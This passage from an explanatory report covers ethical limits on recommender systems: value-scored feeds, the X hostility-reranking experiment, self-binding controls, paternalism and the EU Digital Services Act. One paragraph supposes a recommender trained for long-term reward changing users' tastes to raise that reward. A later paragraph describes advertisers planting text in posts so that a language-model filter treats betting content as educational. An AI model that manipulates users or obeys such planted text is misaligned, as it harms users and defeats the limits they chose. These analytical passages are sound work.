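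Rankings that respond to users may have stronger effects than fixed ones. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) tested this in simulations and in experiments with hundreds of people, whose activity continually updated the rankings. Rewarding engagement and personalising the rankings increased extremism and polarisation.

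The clearest field evidence of a lasting feedback loop concerns engagement rather than opinions. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a large randomised experiment on a platform that ran a temporary campaign to promote social good. The recommender learned from what people did during the campaign and changed their feeds, which unintentionally made the platform more engaging even after the campaign ended. The campaign may only have revealed interests people already had, in which case the recommender served their tastes without changing them.

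None of these experiments tested whether a recommender trained for long-term reward learns to change people because doing so increases its reward. To test that, researchers could randomly assign users to a recommender trained for either short-term or long-term reward for several months, then give both groups the same random recommendations for a while and compare their choices. If the groups still chose differently, the recommenders would probably have changed users' tastes, not just what they were shown. But a platform that suspected its recommender of changing users' tastes would need a good reason to expose people to it for an experiment.

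## Scoring posts by the values they express

A service can limit betting posts or dieting videos only if someone has labelled them by subject. Language models can also label posts by the values they express, such as tolerance or respect for tradition. A feed can then rank posts by these labels instead of by predicted engagement.

### From a list of values to a feed

Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, built such a feed for X in four steps:

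1. Choose a list of values. They used 19 basic values from a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz.
2. Have a language model score each post for each value. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. It reads the post's text, images and links, and gives each value a whole number from 0 (not expressed) to 6 (strongly expressed).
3. Give each value a weight between −1 (show me less) and 1 (show me more). Users can set the weights with sliders, or researchers can work them out from a questionnaire.
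4. Multiply each score by its weight, add up the results and sort the posts by their totals. Posts with equal totals stay in X's original order.

Suppose the man who is trying to stop gambling gives caring a weight of 1 and wealth a weight of −0.5. X would show him these three posts from top to bottom. (The scores are invented.)

| Post | Caring | Wealth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A casino promises a life of luxury | 0 | 6 | −3 |
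| A gambler gives his jackpot to a children's hospital | 6 | 5 | 3.5 |
| A nurse thanks her colleagues | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The gambler's post, for example, gets 1 × 6 − 0.5 × 5 = 3.5. The new feed reverses X's order, with the nurse's post first and the casino's last. If the man had set the weight for wealth to −0.25, the gambler's post would have scored 4.75 and come first.

None of the 19 values is about gambling, so the closest one he can adjust is wealth. Even if he lowers its weight to −1, the gambler's post still scores 1 and ranks above a weather forecast that expresses neither value and scores 0. Because the total is a weighted sum, the values he likes in a post can outweigh the ones he wants to avoid.

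GPT-4o also gives a post 0 for a value whether the post contradicts that value or has nothing to do with it. A post that insults immigrants therefore gets the same tolerance score as a football result. Someone who sets tolerance to 1 will see tolerant posts first, but this setting won't rank the insult below the football result. That would require a separate score for hostility.

### Can people recognise their own values?

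Schwartz arranged the values in his theory in a circle. Neighbouring values, such as caring and equality, have similar motives, while opposite values, such as caring and achievement, tend to conflict. He also sorted them into four groups: concern for others and for nature, personal success, openness to change, and stability. Jahanbakhsh and her co-authors chose this theory because a feed can't promote every value at once, and the circle shows which values compete.

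In the first study, 141 American X users filled in a questionnaire about their values. The researchers took each person's four highest-ranked values among those that appeared in the available posts, and ranked about 270 posts from that person's feed by each value separately. For each value, they showed the person the top 20 posts next to the top 20 in X's order, without saying which was which, and asked which feed reflected the value more.

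Participants chose correctly 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and 37% of them got all four right, compared with about 6% for guessing. They recognised caring 90% of the time but respect, meaning not upsetting or harming others, only 47% of the time, though only 17 people judged the feeds for respect. Some values may be harder to explain to people, or X's ranking may already favour them, leaving less of a difference to notice.

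In the second study, 250 people set the sliders themselves. Depending on their group, they could move up to one, two, three, four, five or all 19. They then tried to identify which feed of new posts used their settings. People who had moved one slider succeeded 73% of the time, compared with 62% for those who had moved more than one. Moving more than two made little further difference.

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues use recognition to test whether a feed still reflects the user's settings after posts are scored and sorted. With a single value, it mostly does. With several values, people failed to spot their own feed almost four times in ten, which is a weak basis for trusting the sliders with anything important. People may also recognise a feed without preferring it, and because each person used the system in a single session, the studies can't show whether anyone would choose such a feed over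 X's for a month.

### What people asked for

In the second study, 47 people could move all 19 sliders. Their settings correlated only moderately with their questionnaire answers (0.39 on average). This makes sense because people don't necessarily want to read about what they value. For example, someone who cares a lot about personal security may not want a feed full of posts about burglaries.

The new feeds put more emphasis on other people's welfare. The researchers measured how strongly each feed expressed a value by adding up its posts' scores for that value, giving more weight to posts near the top. Values concerned with others and nature rose by an average of 4.5, out of a largest possible rise of 42.4, and values concerned with personal success rose by 1.3. X's own ranking had expressed pleasure and novelty most strongly.

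The new order was almost uncorrelated with X's (the rank correlation was 0.06), so about 47% of pairs of posts swapped places. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues conclude that current algorithms don't reflect the values users want to see. But they compared only the order of posts that X had already picked from the whole platform, and that selection may have suited users' values better or worse than the order did.

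### A library of 78 values

Even nineteen sliders may leave out the value a person has in mind. In *Alexandria*, Kolluri, Su and colleagues (2025) built a browser extension for X with 78 sliders. They started with 145 values from six published lists, three from psychology and three about social media or recommender systems.

They first removed every value that a single post can't express, such as "Diversity of Content", which only a whole feed can have. For the same reason, scoring posts one at a time doesn't solve the problem of the ten accurate crime reports that together mislead the reader. The researchers then merged values that usually appeared in the same posts.

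A smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, rates each value as absent (0), weak (1) or strong (2). In a check of 12 values, it agreed with human annotators 81% of the time about whether a value was present. Collecting and reordering about 70 posts takes five to ten seconds, much of it spent waiting for X to supply them. A platform already has the posts, and it could score each one when its author publishes it, because the score doesn't depend on who is reading.

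Kolluri and colleagues interviewed 12 people, ten of whom preferred the full library to a single list. One interviewee noticed the value "Obedient", thought of videos about "trad wives" (women who promote traditional domestic roles) and decided those videos were not for her.

In a larger experiment, 44 people got the full library and 213 got one of the six lists. Those with the library most often asked for more knowledge, usefulness and wisdom, and for less spam, collectivism and "Adherence to norms". Even for the least popular value, "Committing", 32% of them moved the slider. People with a single list named 84 values or sets of values that were missing from it, and the library covered 55 of these. Those it didn't cover included accumulating great wealth and "queerness".

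The weight people gave a value depended on which other values they could choose. "Equality" had an average weight of 0.50 among people with a short list that included it, but only 0.07 among people with the full library. Kolluri and colleagues suggest that the second group used more specific values instead, such as tolerance and compassion. If so, they may have cared about equality just as much. A designer therefore can't read a slider's position as a measure of how much a value matters to someone.

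Scores for similar values also add up. If a user gives more weight to both "Helpful" and "Care, compassion, empathy", a post about a volunteer can score on both, while a carefully checked news report may score only on accuracy. The user may then see far more posts about volunteers than news reports, without having meant to rank kindness above accuracy.

### Do people see the same values in a post?

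A value score assumes that the post expresses measurable values. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Whose Values?* by having 1,079 Americans rate 5,211 posts from X for Schwartz's 19 values. Each person rated 30 posts after training and a short comprehension test on the values.

Raters often disagreed about which values a post expressed. One post was about an American football player who publicly thanked his fourth-grade teacher. One rater thought his gratitude towards someone who had helped him expressed caring and dependability, while another saw a story about the player's success. Both readings are reasonable, and more training wouldn't necessarily make the raters agree. For eight of the 19 values, how strongly people held the value helped predict whether they would see it in a post.

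To measure agreement, the researchers calculated the correlation between the orders in which two raters ranked the 19 values for the same post.

| Whom each person's ratings were compared with | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o without extra training | 0.165 |
| Another person | 0.201 |
| The average of the other raters | 0.260 |
| GPT-4o trained on posts that people agreed about | 0.294 |
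| A model personalised to that rater | 0.334 |

These figures understate how closely the raters agree. If two raters each give a 1 to one value and a 0 to the other 18, but choose different values, their correlation is slightly negative even though their scores are nearly identical. The differences between the rows are therefore more informative than the figures themselves.

GPT-4o without extra training agreed with people less than they agreed with each other. In the slider study, however, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues found that GPT-4o's scores were closer to the average human rating than a typical person's were (off by 0.95 points instead of 1.07). Both results can be true. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues gave the model two worked examples, which may have helped. A model can also do well on their measure by giving low scores when most ratings are low, even if it gets the order of the values wrong,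 which is what the correlation measures.

Raters differed most about caring and humility, and least about personal security. Few posts express personal security, and raters who all answer 0 agree automatically, so the low disagreement doesn't show that this value is easy to judge. The disagreement about caring is more worrying, because caring is one of the values that a kinder feed would most likely promote.

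### What personalised scoring gains

One response to disagreement is to predict which values each reader would see in a post. Epstein and colleagues asked every rater the same 25 questions, which had divided an earlier group of 51 people. Each question asked how strongly a particular post reflects a particular value. A statistical model for each value then combined a person's answers with the scores from the trained version of GPT-4o.

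Training GPT-4o on posts that people agreed about raised the correlation from 0.165 to 0.294, and personalisation raised it further to 0.334, so about three-quarters of the total improvement came from better general scores. Personalisation helped men and Republicans more than others, perhaps because the general scores fitted them less well. The test used new posts but the same people, so new users might gain less.

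Personalised scores make sense for values that users want to see more of. If the man who gave caring a weight of 1 doesn't find the football player's post caring, it shouldn't rise in his feed just because most other people do.

They make much less sense for limits that protect others. Some TipTop users who seek out posts attacking Muslims may see nothing hostile in them. If the platform used each viewer's own perception of hostility, it would deduct nothing from those posts' scores for these users. As with X's weight on predicted reports, the limit would no longer be exogenous. Such a limit needs one standard for all viewers, even though people disagree about what it should be.

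### Raising and lowering hostile posts on X

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment on X in which the researchers chose the values themselves. They changed how often people saw hostile political posts during the 2024 US presidential campaign. The detailed results here come from the study's preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024).

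A language model picked out political posts and then checked each one for eight signs of hostility or of contempt for democracy, such as partisan animosity, support for partisan violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. A post with at least four of these signs counted as hostile.

The experiment lasted ten days, and 1,256 people completed it. A browser extension did not change anyone's feed for the first three days. For the next seven, it moved hostile posts down for one group and added hostile posts from other participants' feeds for another. Each group had its own control group with unchanged feeds. The table shows how each group differed from its control group. Warmth, anger and sadness are measured on scales from 0 to 100.

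| Outcome | Hostile posts lowered | Hostile posts raised |
|---|---|---|
| People in the comparison, including controls | 727 | 529 |
| Exposure to hostile posts | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth towards the other party, after the experiment | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| Warmth towards the other party, while using the feed | +3.2 | −2.6 |
| Anger while using the feed | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness while using the feed | −3.7 | +4.4 |

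Piccardi and colleagues compare the changes in warmth after the experiment, about two degrees, to roughly three years of the long-term rise in hostility between American parties. The estimates are imprecise, and the true effect of lowering hostile posts could plausibly be anywhere from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. The researchers measured warmth the day after the experiment ended, so the effect may have faded soon afterwards. They could no longer detect the differences in anger and sadness on that day.

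Participants were probably not just giving the answers the researchers wanted, because about three-quarters said they had noticed no effect on their experience. The results apply to a fairly narrow group, though, since all the participants were American Democrats or Republicans who used X on a computer and had feeds in which at least 5% of the posts were political.

Reposts, likes and time on X didn't change significantly. A platform might therefore be able to rank hostile posts lower without losing much engagement, although the study could have missed a small loss that would matter to a company of X's size.

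Other experiments have found smaller effects. According to Science Media Centre Spain (2025), the one-week experiment's results contradict earlier research on Facebook and Instagram, conducted with their owner, Meta. Those earlier experiments made broader changes, such as showing posts in chronological order or reducing posts from like-minded sources, and didn't single out hostile posts. In the six-month test of five alternative rankings on three platforms, Stray and colleagues found that the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other narrowed by 1.5 degrees. The six-month test and the one-week experiment used different measures and rankings, but the six-month result gives little reason to expect that a two-degree effect after a week would keep growing for months.

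### A lower rank still allows exposure

The X experiment changed how many hostile posts people saw, but it didn't set a limit. Participants viewed an average of 158 posts a day. Before the change, about 10.6% of the posts in their feeds were hostile, or roughly 17 a day. A 91% reduction leaves about one or two a day. The extension only moved the posts further down, so people who kept scrolling still reached them.

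The researchers deliberately ranked posts lower instead of removing them. "We didn't remove anything," Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University, explaining that removal might raise concerns about censorship. If the aim is to reduce hostility across a population, cutting exposure by nine-tenths achieves most of what a ban would, and nobody loses access to a post.

Moving posts down the feed isn't enough for every purpose. One or two posts a day that encourage self-harm could be very dangerous for a vulnerable teenager, and someone who scrolls late into the night will see the most. The extension moved an average of 85 posts a day per person, but the median was only 22, so some people had far more hostile posts further down their feeds than others.

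The protection a low rank gives also depends on where the feed stops. In the slider study, each feed showed only the top 20 of about 210 posts, so a low rank had the same effect as removal. A feed that keeps loading posts has no such cut-off. If every available post about an election is hostile, one of them still has to come first.

The rule for what counts as hostile would also need to change before a platform could use it as a limit. A post that calls for violence against the other party but shows only two of the other seven signs has a total of three, so it stays where it is, while a post with four milder signs moves down. Counting signs is reasonable for measuring the general tone of a feed, but it ignores how serious each sign is. A limit on calls for violence should apply to any post that contains one, however many other signs it shows.

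Value scores and limits can work together. The man trying to stop gambling could have the feed remove betting posts first and then rank the rest by how caring they are. The feed would remove the post about the gambler's gift to the hospital, however generous the gift was.

### Limits written in plain language

Sliders can't express conditions. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues give the example of a user who wants to see the values of caring and the safety of society only in political posts. They suggest that future systems could let people describe such wishes in their own words. A CP-net could represent some such conditions, but few people would want to write one.

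The man could instead write, "Leave out posts about gambling, including stories about winners, but keep news about treatment for addiction." A language model can apply this sentence to unlabelled posts, and he can change it without knowing how the ranking works. The limit's reliability depends on how the model applies the sentence.

In one design, the model checks one post at a time against the instruction, and ordinary software removes every post the model judges forbidden. The model can misjudge a post, but once it rejects one, a high predicted reward can't restore it. In another design, the model receives the instruction, the user's history and a hundred posts, and chooses the best ten. This is more flexible, but the model has to weigh the instruction against everything else it has been told to do. Nothing outside the model enforces the instruction unless the platform also checks the finished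 list.

Even the first design makes mistakes. In the earlier test of personal comment filters, the language model confused threats with harmless uses of words such as "shoot". Suppose 5 of 100 posts are about gambling, and the model catches 80% of these but wrongly rejects 10% of the others. The feed then removes four gambling posts and nine or ten harmless ones, and the man still sees one gambling post. He can't correct the wrongful removals unless the platform lets him look through the removed posts.

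Some mistakes come from the instruction. The man didn't specify whether a charity raffle or a tip about buying shares counts as gambling. The model will classify such posts anyway, and it may classify similar ones differently. It would be safer to ask him about a few borderline posts before the limit takes effect and add his answers to the instruction as examples.

Advertisers also have a reason to look for loopholes. A bookmaker could avoid words that suggest betting, and could also add text to a post telling the model that the post is educational. The added text can work only on a system that follows written instructions, because such a system can mistake part of a post for an instruction.

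The meaning of the limit may also change when the platform replaces its language model, because the new model may interpret the same sentence differently. To check for this, the platform could keep a set of posts that the man has already judged, including borderline ones, and test each new model on them before using it on his feed.

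## Who sets the limits, and who may override them

A man who is trying to stop gambling can delete the instruction he wrote to keep betting posts out of his feed, and on a bad evening he might do so within seconds. A limit protects him only if someone can hold him to it, and that person needs a good claim to decide what he sees. The claim could belong to the user himself, a parent or doctor, the platform, or the public that lives with the consequences.

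### Users who bind themselves

Users have the most obvious claim to set the limits, because the limits concern their own lives. *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Bonicalzi, De Caro and Giovanola, 2023) distinguishes autonomy as the capacity to govern oneself from autonomy as the right to have others respect one's choices rather than arbitrarily override them. People need the capacity in general to have the right, but they don't lose the right by failing to govern themselves on one occasion. So a man who gives in to a betting post is still entitled to set limits on his own feed.

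A user who sets his own limit is also the person it has to stop. The film recommender that Mattei and his colleagues built avoids this problem because the parent sets the limit and the child watches the films. In most apps, the same person does both. Mattei told VentureBeat that people using such systems might express preferences for more variety or less time on their phones, but "if you can express them, you can also override them".

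One reply is self-binding, which means making a choice now that is hard to undo later. A feed could offer it in several forms.

| Control | What happens when the man asks for betting posts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder | The feed shows him why he set the limit, then lets him continue | He can dismiss it in a second |
| Delay | The limit ends only if he asks again the next day | A bad spell may last for days |
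| Lock | The limit stays until a date he chose earlier | He can't correct a mistake |
| Keyholder | His sister decides | He depends on her judgement |

Suppose a user feels a strong urge to lift a limit on one day in ten, at random. With no delay, the chance that he lifts it at least once in 30 days is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or 96%. With a one-day delay, which requires him to ask on two consecutive days, the chance falls to about 23%. But if his urges last three days at a time, a one-day delay never stops him from lifting the limit.

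A lock would stop them all, but it would also hold him to a badly written rule. If the feed wrongly hides news about addiction treatment, he can't fix it until the lock expires. A better lock might let him tighten the limit immediately but loosen it only after a delay.

VentureBeat suggests that users could choose a friend or relative to set and control the rules, as some technology executives have tried. The man's sister would learn about his gambling and gain some power over him, but he chose her and can limit her role to this one rule. Neither she nor a lock can stop him from opening another app.

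A user's earlier judgment isn't always wiser than their later one. Someone may set a strict limit out of shame or under pressure from a partner, and later have good reasons to lift it. Delays handle this better than locks, because a user who still wants to lift the limit after the delay can do so.

Many people may never use such controls. Most Kuaishou users hadn't even flagged a video they didn't want, which takes just a moment. People might use a delay or reminder more often if the app offered one at the right time. Experiments are needed to find out which control works best, and the nearest evidence concerns limits that adults impose on teenagers.

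### Parents and doctors

Parents have authority because they are responsible for someone who can't yet govern their own choices. That reason clearly applies to the nine-year-old who would enjoy *Midnight Attic*, but less clearly to Lena, who is 16. If Lena were gay and her parents blocked every video about homosexuality, they would be protecting their own views rather than her.

The best reply is that a parent's authority should narrow as the child grows up. A parent can rule out whole genres for a nine-year-old. For Lena, at 16, the limits should cover only serious risks, and she should know what they are. Teenagers seem to accept this. ICTbusiness' *UK Teens See Wellbeing Benefits from Social Media Restrictions* (2026) reports that participants in a UK government trial broadly supported some restrictions but wanted the rules to vary with age.

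Critics also doubt that parental limits work. Meta studied these limits with the University of Chicago in an internal project called MYST, which became public in February 2026 during a trial in Los Angeles over social media addiction. ProPakistani's *Research Shows Parental Control Does Not Help Social Media Addicted Kids* (2026) reports that time limits and restricted access had little effect on compulsive use, and that teenagers who had been through stressful events found it harder to control their use.

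The evidence is weaker than that headline suggests. According to Geo News' *Parental control ineffective to curb kids' social media addiction*, the project surveyed 1,000 teenagers and their parents, and the plaintiff's lawyer presented the findings. ContentGrip's *Meta’s internal study suggests parental controls don’t curb teen social media overuse* quotes the researchers' conclusion that parental and household factors have "little association" with how attentive teenagers say they are to their social media use.

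A weak association can hide a real effect. Suppose some teenagers would spend five hours a day online without limits, and others three. Only the parents of the first group set limits, which cut use by two hours, so both groups spend three hours online. A survey would show no difference between them, although the limits reduced the first group's use by 40%.

The UK trial tested restrictions directly. EMARKETER's *Teen social media restrictions improved health despite social tradeoffs* reports benefits to health, but also notes that apps such as Snapchat have become a main way for teenagers to stay in touch. Teenagers often got round the restrictions by using other devices, hiding their location with a virtual private network or lying about their age. So restrictions may do some good even if teenagers can get round them. But the trial restricted access to social media, and a limit on one kind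 of video within a feed might work differently.

A doctor's authority comes from knowledge and from the patient's consent. In the warfarin test, the limit protected patients whose quality of life the drug would greatly reduce. Although a doctor knows better what the drug is likely to do, the patient is the better judge of how much that matters. A patient terrified of a stroke may accept side effects that others would refuse. The doctor may therefore stop the software from recommending the drug by default, but an adult patient who understands the risks should be able to have that decision reconsidered.

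### Platforms and the charge of paternalism

The platform's claim to set the limits is that only the platform can detect that Lena has watched thirty dieting videos tonight, and it has to put the videos in some order anyway.

The best objection is that the platform would be paternalistic, restricting people for their own good. Fabbri (2023), in *Social Influence for Societal Interest*, considers this objection to recommenders that aim at social good. The designer of such a recommender may put their own ethical judgements above the interests of users, who may prefer items close to their tastes.

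Fabbri replies with the philosopher Luciano Floridi's argument that some paternalism is compatible with tolerance. The designer may require people to make a choice before they use a service, but may not steer them towards a particular answer or remove options. For example, the video app could tell Lena how many dieting videos she watched last week and ask whether she wants more. If she says yes, she gets the same videos as before. Fabbri thinks companies have a reason to ask such questions, because the answers reveal people's explicit preferences and make recommendations more precise.

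This could help Lena if she hasn't noticed how much she watches. It would do less for the man trying to stop gambling, who already knows that betting harms him. The same person may also give different answers to "Do you want more help with your goals?" and "Have you had enough for tonight?" And an app that learns Lena worries about her weight can use this to sell advertising for diet products.

A platform has a stronger justification for enforcing a limit set by a user or parent than one it chooses itself. It has no right to override a user's or parent's limit because a post would earn more money. If the platform itself decides to limit what an adult sees for their protection, it should at least tell them and let them lift the limit. For example, it should ask an adult who seems to have an eating disorder before hiding dieting videos. It has a stronger case for hiding them from a child.

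### When a recommender supports autonomy

The charge of paternalism is weaker if a feed without limits already interferes with people's choices. Whether it does depends on what autonomy requires. Bonicalzi and colleagues describe two families of views. On the first, people act autonomously when they act on motives they endorse as their own. On the second, they must also be able to recognise and respond to good reasons.

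The two views can conflict in Lena's case. If a month of dieting videos has made her glad to watch more, she endorses what she is doing. On the second view, it also matters whether she would stop if a doctor told her she was dangerously underweight.

Recommenders can support both kinds of autonomy. By filtering out irrelevant options, they can help people with little time to act on their own goals and to compare the options that remain. They can also direct people to reliable experts. Bonicalzi and colleagues reject the idea that an autonomous person must be free of outside influence, since everyone's choices depend partly on other people and circumstances. They see three dangers instead:

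- A recommender can manipulate or deceive people, so that they act on motives they would have rejected if they had had time to think.
- It can reshape people's identities by sorting them into categories. Someone who keeps getting one kind of music may come to see herself as a fan, although that music was never important to her.
- It can weaken knowledge and critical thinking, either by spreading appealing falsehoods or by showing people the same kind of content over and over.

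An attempt at manipulation can wrong someone even when it fails. An experienced user who sees through clickbait can still choose for herself, but the website has treated her as a consumer to exploit.

The same standards apply to ethical limits. If a platform secretly hides betting posts from a man who never asked it to, he can't question the decision, even if the motive is good. A limit on political falsehoods could weaken critical thinking if it removed every challenge to the majority view. Bonicalzi and colleagues suggest letting users see and correct the categories they have been put in. But they warn that a simple explanation may be convincing without describing what the algorithm did.

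### Harm to people who never agreed

Suppose a hiking app recommends a quiet path through a wildlife reserve, and the hikers who take it disturb nesting birds. The hikers love the path and would agree to more suggestions like it, but their consent can't settle whether the app should recommend such paths.

In *Ethical Aspects of Multi-stakeholder Recommendation Systems*, Milano, Taddeo and Floridi use a similar example to argue that society has a stake in recommendations, alongside users, the platform and item providers. In another example, vaccine misinformation spreads on a social platform and lowers immunity across the population, which also endangers people who have never used the platform.

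To prevent this kind of harm, a limit has to cover all users together, because limits that each user sets separately can't do it. Suppose the reserve can take 100 hikers a day before the birds abandon their nests, and half the people who see the recommendation follow it. One more recommendation makes little difference, but if the app shows the path to 400 people in a day, 200 of them go. The app could, for example, show the path to at most 200 people a day.

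Such a limit isn't paternalistic, because it doesn't exist for the hikers' own good. Some of them may support it while hoping for an exception for themselves. Milano and colleagues describe a similar conflict in online shopping. Each shopper may prefer the cheapest product, whatever its packaging, although shoppers as a group would rather have less waste. A single shopper who pays more for less packaging hardly reduces total waste, so it makes sense for her to support a rule for everyone but not to follow it alone.

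Deciding who speaks for the public is harder. A platform may confuse the public interest with its own. Milano and colleagues point out that a dating service may lose customers by finding them a perfect match, and that online shops often promote less popular products to sell more of their catalogue. A shop could easily call that a commitment to diversity. The people who bear the harm, or institutions that answer to them, therefore need a say in the limit. Users shouldn't be able to switch it off the way the man can switch off his betting limit, because it protects other people.

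### Combining the views of people who disagree

The affected people may not agree on what the limit should be. Suppose three residents have to decide how strictly a neighbourhood feed should limit graphic videos of local crimes, on a scale from 0 (no limit) to 1 (a complete ban). Two of them choose 0 and one chooses 1. A general way to combine their views is to pick the *x* that minimises

Σ |*x* − *aᵢ*|^*p*,

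where *aᵢ* is the position of person *i* and *p* is a number of at least 1. A higher *p* gives more importance to large disagreements. For the three residents, the sum is 2*x*^*p* + (1 − *x*)^*p*. When *p* is 1, this equals 1 + *x*, which is smallest at *x* = 0. When *p* is greater than 1, the best choice is

*x* = 1 / (1 + 2^(1/(*p* − 1))).

| *p* | Limit chosen (*x*) | Average distance from the residents | Largest distance |
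|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Very large | Approaches 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

With *p* = 1, the majority gets its way, even if 49 out of 100 residents want a complete ban. With *p* = 2, the result is the average, so everyone has some influence. A very large *p* favours whoever is furthest from the result, however few they are. If 999 residents chose 0 and one chose 1, the limit would be close to 1/2.

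Giving more influence to outlying views also rewards exaggeration. Suppose the third resident wants a limit of 0.6. With *p* = 2, an honest answer sets the limit at 0.2, but claiming to want a complete ban raises it to 0.33, which is closer to what she wants. With *p* = 1, she gains nothing by exaggerating.

Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues (2024), in *Aggregating value systems for decision support*, applied this method to real surveys. They call *p* = 1 utilitarian and an infinite *p* egalitarian. In one test, they combined 795 Dutch municipal residents' rankings of five values that bear on energy policy. Two values tied for first place with *p* = 1, while all five tied in the middle with an infinite *p*. The infinite *p* reduced the largest disagreement with any resident from three places to two, but a tie between all the values gives a policymaker no guidance.

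In a second test, Lera-Leri and colleagues combined the values of 34 European countries, weighted by population. Permissiveness ranked above religiosity when *p* was 1 or 2, and below it when *p* was 3 or more. When every country counted equally, religiosity ranked higher at every *p* they reported. They advise decision-makers to plot how the results change with *p* before choosing it. The plot shows the consequences of each choice, but it also lets someone pick the *p* that produces the result they want. It would be fairer to agree on *p* and the weights before anyone sees the data.

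"Egalitarian" is also a misleading name if people take it to mean that the method protects vulnerable groups. The method protects people whose opinions are far from the consensus, who may not be the people most at risk from the decision. In the population-weighted results, parenthood by same-sex couples got slightly positive scores on both values when *p* was 1, but negative scores when *p* was infinite, which gave more influence to countries with unusual views.

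Basic protections therefore shouldn't depend on *p*. Greene and colleagues would treat them as hard constraints and cap the probability of a breach where the outcome is uncertain. The residents could then decide how many crime videos to allow, but not whether the feed may incite violence against a minority.

Another option is to learn separate policies for groups with different priorities instead of imposing a single compromise. Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, developed an algorithm that groups people with similar priorities and learns a policy for each group. For example, residents who want no crime videos could have a different feed from those who want them all. The algorithm is designed to match each person's preferences closely without creating groups that barely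 differ.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested it only on artificial problems, and they assume people nearly agree on what each value means. The Americans who rated posts from X often disagreed about that. Separate feeds also can't prevent harm to third parties, since a group that enjoys abusive posts would get a feed full of them.

### Why ethical design may not be enough

Even if everyone agreed on a limit, the platform would still have to apply it. In *Beyond Algorethics*, Machidon (2025) argues that designers can't solve the problem alone. "Algorethics", a term associated with the Vatican adviser Paolo Benanti, means building ethical principles into algorithms from the start. Machidon considers this "necessary but ultimately inadequate".

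One of his reasons is that recommenders reduce a person to measurable data and so miss much of what matters about them. This is a serious objection to a system meant to infer someone's values from clicks, but a weaker one to a limit that someone else supplies. If a parent forbids horror films, for example, the service has to identify horror films but doesn't have to understand the child.

Machidon's argument about incentives is stronger. He thinks platforms are unlikely to voluntarily adopt safeguards that conflict with a business model based on engagement. He cites Jonathan Haidt and Zach Rausch's analysis of legal briefs about TikTok, according to which employees knew that the app encouraged compulsive use, but reducing such use was "not a priority for any other team". TipTop would face the same conflict, because the random feed that reduced toxic posts also reduced viewing time.

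Ethical design doesn't always reduce engagement. For example, daily use of X rose in the test of five alternative rankings. The limits most at risk of being overridden are those that protect people outside the platform or restrict the heaviest users, who bring in the most advertising revenue.

Machidon proposes regulation, research that draws on several disciplines, and education. He calls education the most effective defence against manipulation by algorithms and compares it to the bicycle safety lessons that many schools require. He doesn't test this claim, and his comparison also suggests that lessons aren't enough, because a child who rides well still needs drivers to obey the speed limit. Lessons about algorithms might help Lena notice that her feed has narrowed, but they would do little for someone who is attacked in other people's feeds.

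He also wants regulators to require protective measures, particularly for children, and to check whether recommenders meet ethical standards. He acknowledges that there is no agreed way to measure this yet. Without one, a platform could comply by adding a limit so loose that it never changes what anyone sees.

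## Limits set by law

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to find and reduce the risks their recommenders create, but it doesn't define how much risk is too much, so compliance is hard to measure. California has instead banned particular designs for children. A ban is easier to check, but Google, Meta and TikTok are suing the state over it on free-speech grounds.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

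Five articles of the DSA matter most for recommenders. The table follows the text that the Council of the European Union (2022) published.

| Article | Who must comply | Duty | Kind of limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | Online platforms | Explain the recommender's main parameters in plain language | Procedure |
| 28 | Platforms open to minors | Take "appropriate and proportionate" measures to keep minors safe | Mostly design, which the platform chooses |
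| 34 | Very large platforms | Assess the risks that the service creates, including through its recommender | Procedure |
| 35 | Very large platforms | Reduce those risks by "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures | Mostly design, which the platform chooses |
| 38 | Very large platforms | Offer a version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling | Design |

None of these articles specifies which lawful posts a platform may recommend. The DSA's limits on content mostly concern illegal material, such as illegal hate speech, which a platform may have to remove quickly once someone reports it. Lawful dieting videos don't become illegal because Lena has watched many of them.

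Article 27 requires a platform to name the criteria that matter most in its ranking and give reasons for their relative importance. It doesn't explicitly require exact weights like those X has published, and it doesn't require the platform to change them. If a platform offers several ways of ordering posts, it must let users switch between them within the feed.

Articles 34 and 35 also cover harm to people outside the platform. The listed risks include damage to elections, public health, mental well-being and fundamental rights such as non-discrimination. If TipTop were a very large platform in the EU, it would have to consider the people its users' posts attack, even though their distress doesn't lower TipTop's reward. But Article 35 doesn't require a particular remedy, and "testing and adapting" the recommender is one of several measures a platform may take.

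Article 28 is just as open to interpretation. In *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU’s Digital Rulebook?*, Galissaire (2026) notes that the European Commission, which enforces the DSA against the largest platforms, needed more than 60 pages of guidelines to make the article more concrete. The guidelines suggest, for example, adapting recommenders so that minors see less harmful content.

Article 38 is the most specific of the five. Profiling means using personal data automatically to evaluate or predict something about a person, such as their interests. A feed without profiling might show everyone the most popular videos in their country. The EDPB (2025), a board of European data protection authorities, advises platforms to present the profiled and non-profiled feeds equally and not to nudge users towards the profiled one. It also advises them to stop collecting data for profiling while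 the non-profiled feed is on.

Few people seem to use this option. A Commission official quoted in an Armenian news report, *ԵՄ-ն մեղադրում է TikTok-ին «ճագարի անցքեր» ստեղծող ալգորիթմ մշակելու մեջ* (mitk.am, 2026), said that 0.2% of TikTok users choose it. The rest may prefer the personalised feed or may not know they have a choice. Either way, requiring platforms to offer an alternative does little for people who stay with the default.

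### TikTok and addictive design

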